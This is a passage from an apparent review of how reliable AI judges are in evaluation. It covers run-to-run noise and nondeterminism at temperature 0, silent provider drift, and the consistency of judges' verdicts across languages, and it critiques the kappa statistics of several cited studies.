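Real judges make both kinds of error, and Haldar and Hockenmaier's results give a rough idea of the proportions. Qwen 3 was right on 79.4% of the summaries in a single run. If each run had independently had that same chance of being right on every summary, a majority vote of three runs would have been right 89% of the time. The majority vote was actually right 80.6% of the time, so most of Qwen 3's errors recurred in every run or nearly every run.

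Yagubyan instead measured the benefit of voting by how often a few runs gave the same result as the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 87% of the time, three runs 90%, eleven runs 95% and twenty runs 97%, and further runs added little. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. But the majority of 50 runs is the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. More runs also can't remove the effects of the prompt or the choice of judge. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

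### When noise reorders neighbouring systems

Yagubyan estimates that if a judge scored a benchmark of 100 questions once, about 14 of its verdicts would differ from its usual ones, and warns that this could reverse close rankings. Some of these changes would help a model and others would hurt it, so they would partly cancel out in its total. At the published flip rates, a model's number of wins would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about three, which is still enough to reorder two models that are one or two wins apart.

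Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, checked whether repeated runs gave the same scores in their benchmark, which ranks 39 models on tasks for the German public sector. GPT-4o Mini is the judge for several of the metrics. They ran it ten times on 200 items per task, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, and the scores still varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric.

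The models' scores for question answering ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, so the average gap between neighbouring models was 0.21 / 38, or about 0.006. For summaries it was about 0.008. Run-to-run noise is at least as large as a typical gap, so two neighbours could change places if the judge ran again. The risk is somewhat lower than this comparison implies, because the overall scores also include metrics that don't use a judge. A model near the top is very unlikely to change places with one near the bottom, because the full range is at least ten times as wide as any of these intervals.

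The limited number of test questions adds further uncertainty. When Dalerci and colleagues accounted for this, they couldn't statistically distinguish the top model in question answering from 15 others. They recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

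## Identical requests replayed on other days and other servers

Most researchers send requests to their AI judge through a provider's server, which they share with many other customers, and identify the judge in their papers by its model name. This practice relies on the same request to the same model name giving the same reading on another day. Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* and found that it did not hold.

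The researchers had planned to study whether a judge can predict from the first steps of a solution if the final answer will be correct. Before collecting any data, they set thresholds for the judge's stability. The judge missed them in two campaigns, so the study never took place.

### Two missed thresholds

In the first campaign, GPT-4o-mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen 3.7 Plus, saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution's steps and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session and compared how the two runs ranked the four solutions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The median correlation had to be at least 0.90 but was only 0.400. Yet the median change in the probabilities was 0.0067,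 far below the limit of 0.03.

The threshold was stricter than it looks. If d is the difference between a solution's two ranks and n is the number of solutions, the correlation (without ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With four solutions, swapping two neighbours gives a rank correlation of 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Ties aside, at least half of the groups must therefore have come back in exactly the same order. The result also rests on only 31 groups, though 29 of them fell below 0.90.

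In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. The researchers sent 100 requests, then sent byte-for-byte copies at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 of the 100 did. The details they recorded from the server's replies, such as the model name, showed no sign of a change. One of these fields, the "system fingerprint", is meant to identify the server's configuration, but the provider left it empty.

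### Which label means "correct"

An earlier version of the first campaign had failed for a different reason. The judge answered A or B, where one letter meant "correct" and the other "incorrect". When the researchers swapped the letters' meanings, the judge's ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.632.

They then put every question to the judge under both meanings. Let z₁ and z₂ be the log-odds of "correct" under the two meanings, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The judgment s and the label bias b are

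$$s = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{2}$$

Suppose the judge gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct under one meaning and 50% under the other. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so s and b are both 0.69, and the corrected probability is 67%. The same arithmetic separates a preference for an answer from a preference for the first position.

A bias equal for all solutions would not affect their order, but if two solutions differ more in b than in s, exchanging the labels reverses their order. This could easily happen, since the median bias was 0.25 and the middle half of the values ran from −0.19 to 0.88. A further check found a correlation of +0.211 between the rankings under the two meanings, which suggests that exchanging the labels shuffled the order more than it reversed it. The bias was just as large in the later run that scored 0.400, but averaging cancelled most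 of it in that run.

### Solutions too close to rank

The corrected version still failed because most of the solutions were equally good. GPT-4o-mini's solutions were correct 78% of the time, and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions among their four. In a typical group of four, the two closest solutions had probabilities about 0.0000000003 apart, while the judge's readings changed by about 0.007 between repeats. Even the highest and lowest of the four were typically only 0.011 apart, so the order of such solutions is mostly chance.

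The correlation was highest (0.769) when the judge had seen half of the steps. It was zero at 25% of the steps, when the solutions had hardly diverged, and at 100%, when the judge could see the final answers and gave all the correct ones nearly the same probability.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

The judge ran at temperature 0, so identical requests should produce identical rankings. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why they often don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip divides up its sums. The probabilities for a request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If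 two tokens are almost equally likely, that slight difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may then differ.

The lab sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

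Deterministic kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) also found a substantial slowdown and suggests that this may be why providers rarely use such kernels. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes differences that arise when a server reuses stored computations from an earlier request, even if it doesn't batch customers' requests together and handles only one at a time.

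### One set of replays, three agreement rates

The 100 replayed rankings can look poor or nearly perfect, depending on what counts as agreement.

| What has to match | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| The solution in first place | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 4,436 of 4,500 | 98.6% |

Ten solutions form 45 pairs. If two adjacent solutions swap places, the ranking changes, but 44 pairs keep their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by one such swap. The changed pairs were also concentrated in a few rankings. If each pair had independently kept its order with probability 98.6%, only about 53% of the rankings would have stayed the same.

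The right measure depends on how people use the verdicts. Someone who only wants the best answer needs the 95% figure, and someone who turns rankings into training pairs needs the 98.6%. Zhu and Zhang chose the whole-ranking measure in advance, which kept them from picking a more flattering one afterwards. More than one ranking in five changed, which a reader who saw only "98.6% agreement" would probably not guess.

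### Other days and other providers

Waiting a day made no measurable difference to how well repeated runs agreed. The researchers had at first called the second failure "overnight drift", which implied that the model had changed from one day to the next. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days. When the test was repeated over five days in August 2026, the medians were 0.815 for the same day and 0.810 for different days.

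The median agreement for single days in that repetition ranged from 0.780 to 0.825, and the researchers conclude that one day was less stable than the others. The evidence for this is weak, because chance could easily produce such a spread. Their 95% interval for the same-day median in the first round was 0.77 to 0.83 with ten runs, and each single day in the repetition had only five.

Changing the provider didn't solve the problem. Zhu and Zhang sent the requests to four providers, again five times a day on two days.

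| Judge | Median same-day agreement | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | constant |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 19 different values in one day |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.775 | empty |
| Mistral Small | 0.740 | empty |

For all four models, rankings agreed about as often between days as within a day. The fingerprint did not help predict agreement. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while about one in eight of its rankings changed, and GPT-4.1's rankings agreed slightly less often when the fingerprints matched (0.854) than when they differed (0.884). These figures do not measure whether the rankings were accurate.

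### A private server

The researchers also tested an open model on a private server with batch-invariant kernels. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 10.75% of the time when it was running eight other streams of requests. Zhu and Zhang describe this as an 8.4-fold rise, but these figures leave out malformed rankings. The rule that the researchers had fixed beforehand counts malformed rankings as disagreements, which makes the rates 7.2% and 17.0%, a 2.4-fold rise.

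The effect of load is puzzling because batch-invariant kernels are supposed to make load irrelevant. Zhu and Zhang conclude that the kernels were necessary but not sufficient for stable results. But they report no run with the kernels switched off, so their test can't show that the kernels were necessary. It also can't show that batching causes the instability on commercial servers, as they acknowledge.

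### Averaging more calls

Averaging many calls reduces noise, but it would not have fixed the first campaign, because it can't create a difference between solutions that the judge rates as equal. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design in which the judge labels each solution "correct" or "incorrect" many times, and the share of "correct" answers replaces the single probability. Raising the number of answers per measurement from eight to 500 increased the median correlation only from 0.33 to 0.57. The 500-answer version, which would take 748,000 calls, passed the 0.90 threshold in none of 500 simulated trials.

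The outlook is much better for the second campaign. In another simulation, the researchers combined several rankings of the same ten solutions into one by adding up the ranks. Two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time when each used three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. Nine calls per ranking would therefore have met the 99% threshold in the simulation. The researchers warn that these figures reflect noise on one server and that anyone else would need to run a pilot first.

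### Is this a worst case?

Zhu and Zhang's test was close to the hardest possible, because the judge had to rank ten solutions that were mostly equally good, and a change in the order of any two would make the rankings differ. They accept that their task design produced the near-ties, and that judges may be less unstable when the answers are clearly different.

Results from other tasks support this. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 judges evaluated the same items five times at temperature 0, and agreement across the runs was at least 95.5% for every judge and prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judge called Jev, which outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five passes, all on items whose average probability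 was between 40% and 60%.

Zhu and Zhang also built sets of one correct solution and nine with known errors. The judge put the correct solution above a wrong one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error, and only 2.5% of these pairs changed order over four passes. But larger errors weren't reliably easier to detect, so the judge had little basis for an exact ranking of all ten. For four of the five kinds of error, accuracy didn't rise with size, and for one kind the judge usually ranked solutions with the largest errors above the correct one.

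However, close calls are common in ordinary evaluations too, because people often compare models of similar strength. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judging of two closely matched models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Rerunning the same setup on the same day changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved the score by up to four points. So the 22% of changed rankings is not unusual for close calls, but it doesn't generalize to all verdicts, or to a system ranking that averages over many of them.

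### Levels of snapshot identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every study state how precisely it has identified its judge. They distinguish three levels.

| Level | How the study identifies the judge | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Model name only | How the judge behaved during the test |
| L1 | A fixed version from the provider | The weights stayed the same, but the output may still vary |
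| L2 | Recorded weights, software and hardware on a private server, with batch-invariant kernels | Much more repeatable output on a quiet server, if the researchers check it |

L1 may not be enough, although many careful researchers use it and assume that it is. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the company can update the surrounding system, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and this occasionally causes "minor differences in observable behavior". The boundary between L0 and L1 is also unclear. Zhu and Zhang class their campaigns as L0, although the name of their judge included a version date.

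They add a checklist of 24 items for researchers to report. Some identify the judge, such as the model names that the server returned and whether the fingerprint stayed constant. Others describe its precision, including the noise between repeats, the typical gap between the items it has to rank, and how often a stable judge and an unstable one would each pass the chosen threshold. Researchers should also state whether one measurement is a single call or an average of several, and list every run they excluded. If they haven't measured something, they may answer "unmeasured".

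Much of this requires only good record-keeping. Measuring noise and gaps requires a pilot, which Zhu and Zhang estimate at about 2% of the calls they made. With a pilot, they would have known in advance that their judge could not reach either threshold.

### When the provider changes the model

Noise makes verdicts vary around a stable average, so averaging more calls helps. If the provider changes the model, the average itself can move, which is called drift. Further calls then only measure the new average more precisely.

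*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped reasoning step by step, although it was prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

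The paper's first version tested only prime numbers. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that GPT-4 had merely switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite". The figures above come from a later test with equal numbers of primes and composites. They support the objection for the June version, which called 98.7% of the numbers composite, but constant guessing can't explain the March version's 84% accuracy. The study is limited as evidence about hosted judges because it compared versions that OpenAI had openly dated, and none of the tasks was judging.

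Changes to a model are harder to detect when its name stays the same. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for over four months to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared the averages from two periods and checked whether the difference was larger than random regroupings of the same readings would produce. They detected 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes.

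At one change per year, the chance of a change is about 0.3% within a given day and about 15% within two months. The low daily chance fits Zhu and Zhang's finding that waiting a day made no difference, but a study that runs for months faces a real risk of a change partway through. The method detects changes in software and hardware as well as in the model, and it doesn't measure how much any of them would affect a judge's verdicts.

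Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (reported in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

### Thirty days of scores

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, directly measured drift in judgments. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 government actions from −5 to +5 twice a day for 30 days, in September and October 2026. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day. Zhu and Zhang, who changed nothing in their requests, found no such jump. Another 24 days between runs added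 only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

Gradual drift was therefore smaller than the ordinary noise. The large changes were sudden:

- Mistral's scores shrank from an average of 3.20 points away from zero to 2.50 when the company moved the account to a new interface. Its two daily runs also agreed better than before, so a check of repeat agreement would have shown only an improvement.
- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, the share of zero scores rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. It then returned to normal, and Vasilyev found no explanation.
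- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated a set of hypothetical reforms as less effective on six days. On those days, it also gave a different date for the end of its training data.

Vasilyev tested the chatbots for only a month and used consumer interfaces, which companies may change more freely than developer interfaces. The chatbots also scored policies rather than other models' answers. Still, a researcher who had used one of them to judge two models in different weeks of that September could have mistaken a change in the judge for a difference between the models.

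### Checking a judge against fixed items

An announced upgrade can be just as disruptive. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, and replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. Gemma 4 replaced 39% of Gemma 3's top group, though its average score did not change detectably. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group changed. A random draw would have changed about 70%, so Mistral's new scores were nearly useless for selection, although the model still wrote sensible comments on each proposal.

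Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a fixed set of items with the old and new versions of a judge before switching, which takes about 200 calls. They advise against adopting the new version if its scores bunch together, and recommend scoring everything again if the order of the items changes by more than the usual noise. If only the average moves, users can adjust for it.

Replaying identical requests can also reveal unannounced changes to a judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitoring method that regularly gives the judge a fixed set of human-labelled answers alongside new answers from the system under test. If only the new answers' scores fall, the system has probably become worse. If the fixed answers' scores also change by more than noise would explain, the judge has changed.

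## The same answer judged in twenty-five languages

A correct answer is still correct in translation, so a judge's verdict on it should not change with the language. Researchers can test this much as they test repeat agreement, using translations instead of repeated runs. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges this way: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically for many languages. They reported an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 and concluded that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual text.

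The judges worked on five tasks with parallel data: questions about a passage (XQuAD), school mathematics (MGSM), translations (WMT23), summaries (WikiLingua) and the next line of a conversation (XDailyDialog). The five tasks together covered 25 languages, but the conversations came in only four and the summaries in 18, so the judges never saw the same answer in all 25.

The instructions were always in English and named the language of the answer. The judge wrote a sentence or two of explanation, then "correct" or "incorrect" or, in a second version, a grade from 1 to 5. To compute kappa, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater, so GPT-4o's verdicts on the German answers counted as one rater's and its verdicts on the Thai answers as another's.

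"About 0.3" is a generous summary of the published kappas, which average 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades across all judges and tasks. Fleiss' kappa also understates agreement on the grades, because it counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5.

### When nearly every verdict is "correct"

A bigger problem with the yes/no figures is that the judges evaluated the reference answers that came with each data set, so the right verdict was always "correct". Better judges therefore gave that verdict more often, and kappa falls when one label dominates because the agreement expected by chance is very high.

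GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the XQuAD answers, and its kappa was only 0.14. If p is the share of "correct" verdicts, two languages disagree by chance on 2p(1 − p) of the answers, and kappa is the proportion of that disagreement that the judge avoids. The actual agreement between two languages, averaged over all pairs of languages, is therefore

$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\kappa)$$

For GPT-3.5, the disagreement rate expected by chance is 2 × 0.9767 × 0.0233, or 4.6%. The actual rate was 86% of that, or 3.9%, so its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time.

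The table shows the formula applied to five of the published results. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement is low when one label dominates.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96.1% | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, WMT23 | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87.1% | 0.85 |
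| GPT-4o, MGSM | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3, WMT23 | 53.6% | 0.15 | 57.5% | 0.15 |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts there matched across languages less often than GPT-3.5's did on XQuAD. On translations, Llama's kappa is almost twice Qwen's, although Llama's verdicts were far less consistent.

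Statisticians have known about this "prevalence paradox" for decades. *MPR-GUI* (2025), a benchmark for models that operate graphical interfaces, cites a 1990 paper for it and reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.22 for human raters who agreed more than 90% of the time. By contrast, the three judges in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) agreed with one another on 97.5% to 98.7% of answers in Kiswahili and had kappas of 0.94 to 0.97. The judges must have used both labels often to get kappas that high.

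Researchers disagree about how to interpret high raw agreement with a low kappa. In *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates models as sources of political information, three judges passed 96.6% of items on impartiality and were unanimous on 93%, with a kappa of 0.29. The paper treats the kappa as an underestimate and also reports AC1, another agreement statistic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern but concludes that the raw agreement is inflated because the judges call nearly everything "safe".

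Either can be right, depending on whether some of the items deserve the rare label. If a few of the "safe" conversations are dangerous, judges that agree 97% of the time may still be missing all of them. None of Fu and Liu's answers deserved "incorrect", so 96% agreement is good for their material. But a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 100% on both accuracy and agreement, so the study can't distinguish such a judge from an excellent one. It also doesn't test whether judges recognise a wrong answer in every language. Fu and Liu mention that parallel wrong answers are hard to get.

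### GPT-4o on mathematics

Some of the inconsistency is real regardless of the coefficient. GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct MGSM answers, and high standards can't explain rejecting a correct answer in mathematics. Verdicts differed between any two languages on about one problem in five (49 of 250).

Kappa shows whether the errors fall on the same problems across languages. If a judge wrongly rejects a share q of the answers, and it has rejected a given answer in one language, the probability that it also rejects that answer in another is q + κ(1 − q). For GPT-4o on MGSM this is 35%, so when it wrongly rejected a solution in Thai, for example, it would usually have accepted the same solution in French.

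Some of the disagreement between languages could be ordinary noise, because a judge can change its verdict even when the request stays the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier reran three judges on identical requests and found alphas of only 0.27 to 0.79. Fu and Liu report no repeated runs within one language, so there is no comparable figure for their judges and tasks.

### Model size, multilingual training and voting

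Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly improved consistency. For Qwen 2.5, kappa showed no steady trend from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version had a higher kappa than the largest. Aya Expanse became more consistent with size, though only slightly on translations. These kappas are for the grades and, like the others, can fall while agreement rises if a larger model correctly gives more of the reference answers a 5.

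The conclusion that multilingual training doesn't help depends on Aya alone. Aya had the lowest accuracy of the five judges on mathematics (56.3%) but the highest on conversations and summaries. Its average yes/no kappa equalled that of Qwen, a model more than twice its size. This is too little evidence to support the conclusion, since the models differ in many other ways.

Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages. On XQuAD, Cohen's kappa between English and either Spanish or German was 0.30 to 0.61, while on MGSM it fell as low as 0.002 for Telugu. A kappa that close to zero means that a judge's English and Telugu verdicts matched about as often as they would by chance. But kappa alone doesn't show how often they matched. The later *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares three judges in 23 languages and reports both raw agreement with English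 and Fleiss' kappa. Agreement tended to drop in lower-resource languages, but not in all of them. In Albanian, it was 96.8%.

As a remedy, Fu and Liu propose a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. They compare the vote with the least consistent of the three on each task, and the vote wins eight of ten comparisons. It beats the most consistent judge in only two. Voting is therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which judge is most consistent, but a team that can test the judges first would usually do better using the best one alone.

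### Six models writing in three related languages

In most evaluations, models write new text in each language, so there are no parallel answers to compare. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) instead kept the instructions the same and drew the industry, the customer's problem and other settings from the same lists for every language. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. These related languages all express much of their grammar through word endings.

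GPT-5-mini judged 100 conversations per model and language for grammar, readability, coherence and fluency. It also had to infer each conversation's settings, such as whether the support agent was meant to be a person or a bot. The researchers treat the share of settings it recovered as a measure of how well each model had followed its instructions.

They then ranked the six models in each language and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

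| What GPT-5-mini judged | Estonian and Finnish | Estonian and Hungarian | Finnish and Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Readability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Recovered settings | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Chung and Freienthal conclude that a judge's scores for grammar, readability and fluency carry over between languages but that its scores for coherence do not.

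The result for coherence is doubtful, because the average scores in the same paper put the models in almost the same order in all three languages. In Estonian the order is GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. The Finnish order swaps the top two, and the Hungarian order has the top two tied and the bottom two swapped. Kendall's τ for these averages is 0.87 for Estonian and Finnish and 0.83 for the other two pairs, well above zero. The paper's text also gives −0.17 for Finnish and Hungarian, but its full table gives 0.28. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the paper is poor evidence that judgments of coherence fail to transfer.

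The rankings by recovered settings do change. GPT-5-mini recovered 36% of the settings from Claude's Finnish conversations and 75% from its Hungarian ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 62% in Estonian and 34% in Finnish. But either the judge or the writer could be responsible for these differences, since a model may follow the same instructions better in one language than in another. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't fully rule out differences in the conversations themselves.

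The task may also have been too hard to be a useful test. When the researchers tried six judges on the Finnish conversations, each answered only about 48% to 57% of the two-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. This comparison covered only Finnish, so it doesn't show whether the other judges' rankings would also have changed between languages.

Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed the models' average scores by at most 0.11 points. The models' order stayed the same, except that Mixtral and Llama 3.1 8B swapped places on grammar, where their scores were almost equal. This suggests that Fu and Liu's English instructions were not the main source of inconsistency, at least if other judges behave like GPT-5-mini.

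Chung and Freienthal cite the kappa of 0.3 as evidence of systematic inconsistency and don't mention the dominant label. They note that AI judges do even worse than three native speakers, whose kappa was 0.385 when they rated the coherence of 100 Estonian conversations. But the speakers found about 84% of the conversations coherent, so their kappa corresponds to roughly 84% agreement. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 but 96% agreement.

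### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

A better test would include wrong answers. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, built one from six multilingual data sets, randomly pairing each question with its correct answer or an incorrect one. (Fu is also the first author of the 2025 study.) They explain that mostly correct answers could bias the judge towards saying "correct". They don't mention the effect on kappa, which balancing the labels should also remove.

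The labels are balanced, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model used for most experiments, scored not much higher. The table shows its accuracy and its consistency across languages.

| Data set | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0% | 0.22 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 62.5% | 0.20 |
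| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 0.40 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2% | 0.55 |
| Wino-X as translation | 49.0% | 0.26 |

The judge was most consistent on the exam questions but was right on only 56% of them, so measuring consistency alone would have made this look like its best task.

The figures for stronger judges are hard to believe. GPT-4.1 was right on 94.6% of the XStoryCloze items, with a kappa of 0.29. If the correct verdict is the same in every language, the verdicts in two languages can differ only when one of them is wrong, which happens on at most 10.8% of items. With balanced labels, kappa would then be at least 0.78. Perhaps Fu and Lu computed kappa on whether each verdict was right rather than on the verdict itself. Then most labels would be "right", and a kappa of 0.29 would correspond to about 93% agreement.

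Fu and Lu's main proposal is to use the disagreement between languages. The judge translates the question and answer into four other languages and judges each version separately. If the verdicts conflict, it is given all of them with their reasons and judges again, up to three times. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA and from 94.6% to 96.9% on XStoryCloze, with similar gains for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Qwen, it beat asking the model to reconsider in one language by 0.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the data set. The largest gain was on Wino-X, which has only 84 test items, so it amounts to three or four questions.

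They also argue that different languages contain complementary information, because the chance that at least one verdict is right keeps rising as they add languages. That argument is weak for yes/no questions, since ten coin tosses would include the right verdict 99.9% of the time. Simple majority voting across languages didn't help much, and on XCOPA it reduced Qwen's accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0%.

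The same experiment does compare changing the language with rerunning the judge, which the 2025 study did not. When Qwen judged an item repeatedly in one language, the chance of at least one right verdict soon stopped rising, but adding languages kept increasing it. So changing the language altered the verdicts more than rerunning did. Some of the extra variation may come from mistakes in Qwen's own translations.

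### Reasoning before the verdict

In Fu and Liu's tests, asking GPT-4o for a short explanation raised its kappa for grades on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32. With more detailed grading instructions the gain was only 0.01, and on translations it was 0.01 or less whatever the instructions.

Longer reasoning seems to help more, at least with accuracy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off, using a fifth of M-RewardBench, a set of answer pairs translated into 22 languages (with Chinese in two scripts). Reasoning raised accuracy in every language, and the average rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. The gain was smallest for Simplified Chinese (4.8 points) and largest for Persian (13.1), previously the weakest language. The gap between the best and worst languages narrowed from 9.6 to 7.1 points.

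Most of the improvement came from pairs that test reasoning, such as mathematics and code, where accuracy rose from 73.3% to 93.6%. Accuracy on ordinary chat didn't change. The researchers didn't measure whether the judge gave the same verdict on the same pair in different languages, although a judge that is right more often has fewer opportunities to contradict itself. They tested only one small model, and none of the languages was as poorly resourced as Telugu or Swahili.

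Another option is not to show the judge the other language. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, models translate English text into another language and back, and the judges read only the final English. The judges' average scores correlated with human ones at about 0.8 for both high-resource and lower-resource languages. The paper presents this method as an answer to Fu and Liu's concern. It avoids the problem only for tasks that can end in English, and the judges can't detect unnatural phrasing in the intermediate translation.

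### How often researchers check the judge in each language

Since none of these methods guarantees a reliable judge, researchers need to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones in the languages they use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed how often researchers do this. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main computational linguistics archive, found 33 papers published up to November 2025 that used an AI judge in multilingual or lower-resource settings.

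| How the papers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human or gold labels, in every language used | 15 |
| Against human or gold labels, in some of the languages | 3 |
| Against human or gold labels, in English only | 2 |
| Against human or gold labels, languages not stated | 3 |
| For consistency only | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

Twenty-three of the 33 papers validated their judge in at least one language, but fewer than half did so in every language they covered. The review's conclusion that validation is "still mostly done for English only" is too strong, since its own table lists only two papers that validated in English alone. In one, researchers built a judge of conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such ratings already existed.

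The more serious gap is in lower-resource languages. Three of the eight papers with no check used judges in such languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to score text in Nepali, another had three models score answers in Yorùbá, and a third took GPT-4o's preferences as the standard in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili. When researchers did check, the results were often worse than in better-resourced languages. In a study of ten Indian languages, for example, GPT-4's agreement with people on single answers was especially low for Bengali and Odia.

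The review repeats the kappa of about 0.3 as evidence that judges are unreliable, again without mentioning the dominant label. Its recommendation, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that researchers compare the judge with human ratings on at least a small sample in every language, give a margin of error for each, and state which languages they haven't checked.

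## Which languages AI judges favour

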